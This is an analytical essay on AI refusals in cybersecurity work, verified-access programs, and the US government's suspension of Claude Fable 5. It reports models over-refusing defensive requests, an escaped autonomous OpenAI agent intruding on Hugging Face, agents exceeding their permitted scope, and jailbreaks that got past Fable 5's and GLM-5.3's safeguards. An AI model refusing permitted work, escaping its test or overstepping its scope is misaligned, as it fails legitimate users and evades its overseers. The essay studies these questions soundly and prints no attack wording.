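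An approved user can also turn dishonest, and no sign-in method prevents that. Background checks may help, and monitoring can reveal attacks on systems the user has no right to test. But reviewers face some of the same difficulty as the model, since they may not know which targets a client has authorized. A record of each job's scope would make their work easier.

Verifying the user also does not control what the model itself does, as the actions of autonomous agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident showed. Even people acting in good faith can fail to keep an agent within its permitted scope. In Yu and colleagues' trial, most testers with AI went outside the permitted area, while few of those without it did.

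OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises Daybreak users to run agents in isolated environments, specify which systems they may touch, and use a separate automated review to check risky actions before the agent takes them. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained that model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should reduce accidental trespass, but it can't protect a system that the user lists as a permitted target without the owner's permission.

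## What refusals cost defenders

Developers built verified access because their safeguards were blocking legitimate security work. The evidence on how often this happens comes mainly from a study of 2024 models, an intrusion at Hugging Face and complaints from security professionals. Hardly any of it measures how much harm the refusals do.

### Requests from a student competition

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live computer systems against professional red teams. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,390 requests from the competition and AI models' replies to them. All eight authors work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. Each request stood alone, with no follow-up questions. The competition permitted the students' work, so the study counts every refusal as mistaken.

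The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. The rate varied a great deal with the model, the task and the wording.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| About system hardening | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
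| About log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorization | 11.6% |

Hardening means changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into. Few kinds of security work are more purely defensive, so a refusal rate of 43.8% is surprising.

All three models date from 2024. OpenAI has since introduced partial answers, and Anthropic has added new classifiers and rewritten its rules several times. A current assistant might refuse these requests more often or less often, so 12.2% is a poor estimate for 2026. The study also includes only one model of each type, so Claude's higher rate doesn't show that safety-focused models in general refuse more. It may reflect Anthropic's choices in 2024.

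### How the study counted refusals

Campbell and colleagues identified refusals with a program that searched the replies for typical phrases, such as "I can't help". The program also counted as refusals any replies that described something as "potentially malicious" or "potentially dangerous". A good answer about a suspicious file could easily contain those words, as could good advice about which services to switch off. This may partly explain why malware analysis and hardening have the highest refusal rates.

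Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The program had marked 50% of them as refusals, while the researchers, by majority vote, marked 35%. The program and the majority agreed on 80% of the replies, which implies that the program wrongly marked about 35 answers as refusals and missed about 5 refusals.

The refusal rates published by Campbell and colleagues are not necessarily upper bounds, although the paper concludes that they are. Refusals were much more common in the checked sample than in the full set, so false positives and missed refusals have to be scaled separately. Removing 35% of the 291 labeled refusals as false positives leaves about 189. If 5% of the other 2,099 replies were refusals that the program missed, they add about 105, for a total of 294. The overall rate may therefore be about right even though many individual labels are wrong. The rates for particular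 tasks are less reliable because the errors may be concentrated in some of them.

It was also not obvious that a stranger should answer every request. One student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The tool may have been fine for the competition, but the model could not confirm where the student would use it.

### Why attack words explain so few refusals

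Models refused requests containing one of the study's eleven attack words, which include "exploit", "payload" and "shell", 2.72 times as often as other requests. Yet when Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from attack words and claims of authorization, their predictions were little better than guesses.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a predictor separates refused requests from answered ones. It is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used attack words and claims of authorization together scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning, scored 0.827.

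The two results are compatible because attack words were rare. The published rates imply that about 118 of the 2,390 requests contained one, and that models refused 36 of those. The other 255 refusals involved none of the eleven words. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused request has about a 12% chance of containing an attack word and the answered request about a 4% chance. In roughly 85% of pairs, the words don't distinguish the two requests. Attack words alone would therefore score only about 0.54, even though models refused requests containing them nearly three times as often.

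Campbell and colleagues infer that models refuse requests whose meaning is close to that of harmful ones, rather than reacting to single words. That fits with refusal training, in which a model generalizes from examples of forbidden requests. But embeddings capture topic, style and vocabulary as well as meaning. If some students sent nearly identical requests, refusals may also have been easier to predict than they would be for new requests. And since the predictor was predicting the program's labels, it may partly have learned which questions lead to answers that mention something "potentially malicious".

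The difference in refusal rates between requests with and without attack words doesn't prove that the words caused the refusals. The paper describes the two groups as semantically equivalent, but they were different requests, and those that mention exploits may tend to ask for riskier things. A better test would change only the words in each request. The only rewriting test with published results removed claims of authorization and kept the attack words.

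### Claims of authorization

Models refused 21.8% of the requests that claimed authorization, compared with 11.6% of the others. The study defined such claims broadly, counting any mention of "our network" or a competition. Models refused 50% of the requests that contained both a claim of authorization and an attack word. That is the highest rate in the study, but the published figures imply that it comes from only ten requests.

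The researchers then had an AI model rewrite the refused requests without the claims, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so more than a third of the refused requests got an answer. This is better evidence than the simple comparison because the underlying tasks stayed the same.

However, a model can respond differently to the same request, so some refused requests would have succeeded without any rewriting. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on a test by the evaluation company Arena, 15 open-weight models complied with dangerous requests about 15% of the time, but when Arena made each request five times, they complied at least once with 28.8% of them. Campbell and colleagues needed to resend some refused requests unchanged for comparison. Their published example also changed whom the tool was for, so the claim of authorization wasn't the only difference.

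It may even be reasonable for a model to distrust such claims, since GTG-1002 made them too. Every request in the study came from a defender, so the data don't measure how often attackers make them.

The study also doesn't measure how much refusals harmed defenders. It counts a refusal that a student gets around in ten seconds the same as one that leaves a server exposed. Campbell and colleagues write that they compared the teams' refusal rates with their competition scores, which would have been a useful first measure, but they don't report the result.

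### A refusal during a real intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face investigated an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent had carried out over a weekend. Its staff wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable.

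The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

The case is good evidence that safeguards can block urgent, plainly defensive work. Rewording the requests would not have helped much, since the material under investigation was attack code. But Hugging Face doesn't say how long the refusals delayed the analysis or whether the intruder did more damage in the meantime. The company advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

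In *The safety penalty*, David Bianco (2026) of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues that each refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand while the attacker carries on. Bianco says the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, and thinks most organizations lack the expertise to make such a switch. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and keep a fallback, or use a model that doesn't refuse.

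Bianco's argument is mostly an interpretation of the Hugging Face case, so it doesn't count as a second incident. It offers no figures from Talos's own investigations, though Talos responds to many intrusions and could probably collect them. A follow-up from Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* adds that refusals can slow or halt investigations run by AI agents, a concern Campbell and colleagues share. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent may fail without telling anyone and leave a system exposed. Neither source gives an example of such a failure.

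### Security professionals who switch models

Press reports from late July 2026 describe professionals moving to open-weight models. In Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complains of inconsistent answers and limits that change almost daily, even within the verified-access programs. He says this drives serious researchers to models such as GLM. An unnamed researcher at a maker of smartphone components says that Anthropic's tools become almost useless outside its program once they detect security work.

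Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explains in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that testers need exploits to rule out flaws that are unreachable or depend on a rare configuration.

People switch to local models for secrecy as well as to avoid refusals. Paolo Stagno is the technical chief of Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits. His team uses leading hosted models to take software apart, but looks for flaws and writes exploits with models on its own machines. An unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and Stagno doesn't want one to leak through a provider. Crowdfense would have reason to keep this work on its own machines even if hosted models never refused.

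The two articles quote several of the same people, so their evidence comes from one small group of professionals, whom journalists chose because they had something to say. These accounts can show what kinds of problems occur, but not how common the problems are.

./techtipsy's November blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) gives a more ordinary example. A senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product. Claude Code found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer also objects to the verification process, which involves waiting for days, providing an identity document and losing exemptions from data retention.

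If the account is accurate, the refusal was probably a mistake even by Anthropic's standards. The company's published rules for Fable 5 list fixing known flaws as benign, and it has acknowledged that a classifier it added in mid-2026 interrupts ordinary coding more often. People who get such refusals may never apply for verified access, because they don't think of themselves as security professionals.

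### A score for both kinds of error

Many safety tests measure only how often a model refuses harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis released an index that also measures how often models answer harmless requests. The index averages the two rates, giving more weight to refusing harmful requests (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026).

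An average can hide how often a model refuses harmless requests, which is what a defender most wants to know. Suppose the index gave refusals of harmful requests twice the weight of answers to harmless ones. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score about 92.7, the same as a model that refused 90% and answered 98%. But the first model would refuse ten times as many harmless requests as the second.

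The index also deliberately begins with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. That makes the correct answer clear, but it leaves out most of the disputed work, such as writing an exploit to test a fix. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model would have helped Hugging Face. The index is still a useful check on the claim that models must refuse many harmless requests to refuse harmful ones. Later versions may cover requests that depend more on judgment.

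### Whether attackers avoid the burden

Łukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, argued in response to the Hugging Face incident that safeguards put defenders at an "asymmetric disadvantage" when attackers can still get capable models elsewhere. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that Olejnik expects the gap to widen as open-weight models improve. Dozens of security leaders had voiced a similar fear about government restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

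Defenders can download open-weight models too, so the argument that refusals hurt them more than attackers depends on attackers being able to switch models more easily. A company may forbid its staff to use a Chinese model or lack the machines to run one, while a criminal doesn't need a company's approval. Attackers also choose when to attack and can set up their tools beforehand, whereas a defender may not discover that a model refuses until an intruder is already inside. Hugging Face's advice to prepare a second model would remove much of that disadvantage, but small organizations may not be able to afford it.

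The Hugging Face attack is an odd example of the imbalance. The attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately removed its safeguards, so it avoided refusals in a way that no ordinary criminal could copy.

Saxe (2026) makes a broader version of the argument in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Saxe reasons that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on hosted models, because dedicated teams watch for misuse and block it. Attackers can instead take an open-weight model that is a few months behind, remove its refusals and train it further for attacks. Saxe therefore wants strong security abilities to be widely available in hosted models, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

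Anthropic's records of GTG-1002 and the 832 accounts it banned contradict part of this. They show that some attackers accept the risk of monitoring, but not what share of attackers choose hosted models.

Evidence about the alternatives is also mixed. Open-weight models refuse many dangerous requests as released, and in Arena's test they complied with an average of 11.6% of requests related to cyberattacks. But across all types of request, compliance ranged from 3.6% for the strictest model to 44.2% for the most permissive. This range matters because an attacker needs only one model that is good enough.

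*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that by September 2026 GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, an ability Anthropic had announced in Claude Mythos Preview about five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and benefits from a finding that its own safeguards hold. They also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

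### What weaker substitutes cost attackers

An attacker who has to use a good substitute with last spring's abilities may still fail against a target that a newer model could have broken into. Anthropic's partners found many serious flaws with Mythos Preview while few attackers had anything similar, so a five-month lead had some value. Bianco replies that hosted models were far enough ahead a few months before August 2026 to justify the trouble of refusals, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning.

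A large open-weight model also takes expensive hardware to run, though attackers may be able to use somebody else's. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied thousands of open-source model deployments over 293 days. The companies warned that criminals could take over the computers running these models and use them for spam, phishing or disinformation. The research shows that attackers have this opportunity, but it is weaker evidence of how many take it.

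The uplift an assistant gives attackers depends on what they could use instead. Refusing a routine task that GLM-5.3 can do well may protect almost nobody, but refusing to look for a subtle flaw that only the strongest hosted model can find may protect many people. The unequal-burden argument is therefore much stronger against refusals to analyze logs than against refusals to write new exploits.

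### Small delays and rare disasters

Refusals could prevent more harm than they cause even if they hinder far more defenders than attackers. Suppose defenders send 100,000 requests and a model refuses 12,000 of them, roughly the rate in the Scale AI study. If each refusal wastes ten minutes of work worth $10, the total cost is $120,000. Preventing one attack that would have done $1 million of harm far outweighs that cost.

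But refusals can also occasionally cause defenders large losses. Suppose 12 of the 12,000 refusals happen during live intrusions, and each gives the intruder time to do another $50,000 of damage. That adds $600,000, five times the cost of all the small delays, and brings the total cost to $720,000. Refusing is still worthwhile if it reliably stops the $1 million attack. If the attacker has an even chance of succeeding with an open-weight model instead, the expected benefit falls to $500,000 and refusing does more harm than good.

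These figures are invented, and modest changes to them reverse the result. They still suggest that the number of refusals is a poor measure of the harm to defenders, because much of that harm comes from the few refusals that happen when defenders most need help.

Verified access could remove some of those refusals without helping attackers. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told reporters that developers should control who gets which abilities instead of simply removing safeguards. OpenAI took a similar approach with Hugging Face, which had joined its trusted-access program by July 21, five days after publishing an account of the intrusion. The access came too late to help with that intrusion but should help with the next incident.

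Even Anthropic's two-day target for its defensive tier is slow when an intruder can move through several systems in a weekend. Organizations need to enroll before they need help, and those without a security team are the least likely to enroll. Verified users may still get refusals, as Thompson's complaint suggests.

If professionals leave hosted models before getting verified access, attackers may make up a larger share of the people who send security requests to those models. The developer would then have more reason to refuse, and more professionals might leave. This effect would be weaker if attackers left for the same reasons, so its size depends on how quickly each group leaves.

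### Evidence that would decide the question

The cheapest useful study would send the competition's requests to current models several times each, through both ordinary and verified accounts, and have people label the replies. This would show how much the replies have changed since 2024 and how many false refusals verification prevents. Developers could add figures for their own services, counting fully blocked requests separately from those an older model answered.

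Measuring the time lost requires data from incidents. Response teams already record when they detect and contain an intrusion, and they could also record each refusal, what they did next and when they resumed work. Researchers could then test the effect directly by giving a recorded intrusion to two groups of responders, one with standard safeguards and one with verified access, and comparing how long each takes to find the intruder's route. Hugging Face's log would suit such a trial, since its staff have already worked out much of what happened.

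Attackers' choices are harder to observe. Police who seize a criminal's computer can see which models it ran, and providers can check whether accounts they banned are linked to later attacks. The most useful evidence would show what attackers do after a refusal. If most switch to an open-weight model within an hour and succeed about as often, Olejnik's objection is right and many refusals only delay defenders. If most novices give up, or keep trying the hosted model until the provider bans them, the same refusals may be worth considerable inconvenience to defenders.

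## Government intervention and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Until June 2026, American AI companies largely decided for themselves which security requests their models would answer. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 for all users, three days after releasing it. Officials acted under export law, although President Trump had signed an order about such models ten days earlier.

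### The American order

Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, provides for a voluntary review of AI models that are unusually good at attacking computers. According to the text in the Federal Register, the director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the developer and the government can choose those partners together.

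The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for models. Other sections direct the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and direct officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools.

Agencies had 60 days to design the review. They finished in early August, but the White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders know about it from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. During the review, the developer limits its employees' access to the model, stores it in a high-security environment and logs who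 uses it.

The framework exempts open models and expressly leaves them unrestricted after release. This is an odd gap in security terms, because nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a check before release matters more.

CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

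### The European code

The European Union's public *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists cyber offense as one of four systemic risks. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The cyber offense risk includes models making attacks much easier for unskilled people and greatly increasing the damage attackers can do, for example by automating the search for flaws or the writing of exploits. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter promise to assess these risks before releasing their most capable models and to report the results to the EU's AI Office.

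Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. But the underlying duties come from the EU's AI Act, so a developer that doesn't sign has to meet them another way. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date the European Commission could start enforcing them. The Commission can ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine developers that don't comply. The AI Office may first open a formal dialogue with the developer, which also has procedural rights.

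The Commission therefore has an explicit power to take a model off the market, which Trump's order does not give American officials. But the Commission's powers had not yet taken effect in June 2026, and American officials found another way to remove a model.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

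Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon called administration officials about this on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate.

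Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving further details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. Both accounts could be true if officials pressed for a withdrawal without explaining the threat.

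The formal letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. It made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's older models stayed available.

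The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on both AI models and access to them unprecedented.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic brought the model back worldwide on July 1 with a stricter classifier.

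### The officials' case

Most of what is known about the officials' reasoning comes from Axios's unnamed sources. The officials believed that a safeguard had failed on a model with exceptional attack abilities. One official said the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. The official said any model at or above that level would need to go through the administration so that the government could harden its own systems first. Officials were reportedly also worried about Chinese access to Mythos.

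They also blamed Anthropic's reaction. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the company had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

The argument holds even if the flaws in Amazon's report weren't dangerous. If one way of asking got past the safeguards, users might have been able to use a similar one to access abilities that no other model had. That possibility would have been hard to rule out in a day.

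### The case against the controls

Anthropic replied the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers on thousands of hours of attempts to defeat the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. It had warned at launch that some narrower jailbreaks would probably get through, so it kept customers' data for 30 days to help detect them.

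Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a new model. That overstates the scope of the officials' rule, which they said applied only to models at Mythos's level. But competitors were approaching that level, and no developer claims perfect safeguards, so the rule would have applied to more companies over time.

The company wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

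Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software. She wrote in her essay for Luta Security that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. In Moussouris's view, their successful requests were the ordinary defensive work of finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix. She argued that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at defense.

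Anthropic alone chose Moussouris as a reader, so she wasn't a neutral referee. But she serves on an advisory committee to the Commerce Department, which issued the controls, and has long experience with vulnerability reports and export law.

On June 14, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and other security leaders published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media soon reported more than 100 signatories, and Axios counted nearly 150 by June 16. The signatories feared that the government was taking useful tools away from defenders while attackers kept theirs. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research.

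Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so their letter can't confirm what the researchers found. It is still good evidence of what experienced professionals expected to lose.

Much of the argument conflated three questions: whether a safeguard had failed, whether attackers gained anything from the failure, and whether withdrawing the models was proportionate.

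### Whether a safeguard failed

Fable 5 did something that its classifiers should have blocked, so a safeguard failed in that narrow sense. Anthropic accepts this and calls the behavior a borderline case within the safety margin. Moussouris won't call it a bypass, because she thinks every model should answer such requests. She disagrees with the rule itself, whereas Anthropic is describing how well the classifier enforced it.

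The demonstration code is harder to place within the safety margin, because Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 classify writing exploits as high-risk work to block. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the company was mainly concerned about the model's ability to write proofs of concept.

Code that tests a patch can also demonstrate the flaw on an unpatched machine, so Moussouris can reasonably call the code defensive and Amazon can reasonably report it as a gap in the safeguards.

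### Whether attackers gained anything

The evidence suggests that attackers would have gained little or nothing from the specific results in Amazon's report. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration. A bypass that adds nothing to what other tools offer gets the lowest level on Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks.

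Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, also said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. Moussouris's description of the test material supports this view, since flaws that are already public give an attacker little new information.

These comparisons don't resolve the officials' main worry. If every model can find a particular flaw, then finding it doesn't show whether the bypass also gives access to what only Fable 5 can do. Epoch AI had a similar problem with benchmarks that were too easy to distinguish Mythos Preview from its rivals. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, and check whether Fable 5 would reveal them when someone used Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique abilities, but its published account doesn't describe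 such a test.

### Whether withdrawal was proportionate

A short suspension can be a sensible response to uncertainty. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on hosted services, so it could switch the model off on Friday and back on a few days later. If there was even a small chance that the bypass exposed attack abilities nobody else had, suspending the model for a few days might have been justified.

However, the controls were a poor match for that risk because they restricted access by nationality, and an American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one. Axios reported that Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out, so the order's new exclusions included allies and foreign residents of the United States.

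The controls also covered Mythos 5. Its users were selected partners who already had the model with fewer safeguards, so they didn't need a way around Fable 5's. The failure of a classifier on Fable 5 doesn't explain taking Mythos 5 away from American defenders, though concern about Chinese access might justify tighter security around it.

A narrower measure was probably available. Anthropic already sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and it could have sent all security requests there while both sides studied the report. Fable 5's many other users would then have kept their service. Officials would answer that they had asked Anthropic to act and it had declined. Anthropic would reply that it couldn't fix the problem because the letter gave no specifics. Without a record of Friday's conversations, it is hard to say how much each side is to blame.

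Defenders also lost less than it may seem. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, defenders could still use them for that work during the suspension. They lost the ability to do harder work that required Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but most of that work was already blocked for ordinary Fable 5 users. The Glasswing partners lost the most, and many of them waited longest to regain access. On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating access for the wider group of domestic and foreign partners.

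S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the controls hadn't gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one. The government may have skipped the review to act quickly, but a review could have brought in its own AI testers before the order rather than after, and they might have noticed that other models could produce the same results.

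The legal basis is also uncertain. One question, raised in the Harvard Law Review, is whether a company "exports" anything when someone abroad types a prompt and receives a reply. Rep. Liccardo described the action as an apparently significant new use of export law with consequences for the wider industry in a June 18 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The government lifted the controls less than two weeks later.

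### What the new classifier changed

During the suspension, Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a classifier that recognizes the behavior in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to only one technique, and an attacker who knows about the classifier would try variations.

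Anthropic hasn't said how much more often the classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging, so it's impossible to judge whether the benefit justifies the interruptions. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would make the model less useful for defense, and Anthropic's own description supports her. Her prediction that the behavior couldn't "meaningfully" be fixed was less accurate, unless she meant that it couldn't be fixed without making the model less useful for defense.

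The fix may not do much to protect anyone from the flaws described in the report. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so the user may get much the same answer from a different model. This makes the block less of a hindrance to defenders, but it also removes most of the benefit for flaws that are easy enough for Opus 4.8 to find. The classifier is worthwhile only if it also stops requests for flaws that are beyond Opus 4.8's ability.

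Along with the new classifier, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that Trump's order created. It is setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. A standing channel like this might have helped on June 11, when Amazon's warning reached the White House through an emergency phone call.

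### What outsiders still can't check

Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter, which sets out the legal terms, on June 16. Most of the technical evidence is not public. Amazon has kept its report private and told Axios that it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments. Officials haven't published any analysis behind their decision.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing group, examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic's summary, the only source for this assessment, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That would be surprising for the old safeguards, since the department had just restricted the model because of a gap in them.

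Keeping a jailbreak secret makes some sense while it still works, but little sense once a classifier blocks it and the underlying flaws are known or artificial. Amazon could then publish the test material and the models' results without the wording that got past the safeguards. Outside researchers could use these to repeat the comparison with weaker models and test more difficult flaws.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

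The government intervened again while Fable 5 was still offline. On June 26, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol to only a small group of partners. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand, and the government had asked for a limited start. OpenAI told officials which partners were taking part.

OpenAI agreed but objected to making such arrangements permanent, writing that they keep "the best tools" from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It described the limits as a short-term step while the government worked out the review process under Trump's order.

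The extent of the government's control is less clear. Fortune (2026), contrasting OpenAI's position with Anthropic's, noted that OpenAI called its participation voluntary. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer, which is a much stronger role than receiving a list of names.

OpenAI's announcement mentioned no failed safeguard, so capability is a likelier reason for the request to OpenAI. On ExploitBench, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text, though it didn't produce a complete working browser attack by itself. Two weeks earlier, an official had said that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On at least one measure, Sol came close enough to that bar to attract attention.

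The preview was also short. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### Voluntary review after Fable 5

The government played a quieter role in OpenAI's next major release. In August, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, it paused, on its own initiative, internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also said it would work with government agencies to test the model. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Lutnick at a G20 meeting in early September that the administration's voluntary review had been a "productive process". OpenAI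 released Astra that week.

OpenAI rated Astra's attack abilities as stronger than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release the government had asked the company to limit in June. Astra's smoother release suggests that early testing can replace emergency orders, though Altman had good reason to be polite to a government that could restrict OpenAI's products.

Critics doubt that any such review is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. One person told Axios on the weekend of the shutdown that companies would no longer risk defying the White House. Adam Conner wrote both the think tank's article and the October essay on the framework, so they represent one critic's view. OpenAI's behavior is consistent with that view, since Altman publicly called the limits on Sol "bad news" but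 accepted them.

The ban on mandatory licensing in Trump's order covers only powers claimed under the order's section on frontier models. The June controls relied on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the government could comply with the ban and still require a license. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary review has to consider both the order and other laws that allow licensing.

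Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner asks Congress to create a temporary power with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, which is close to what Anthropic requested on the night of the shutdown. Under such a law, officials could still have acted on Amazon's warning within a day, but they would have had to tell Anthropic what the problem was and defend the decision before a judge.
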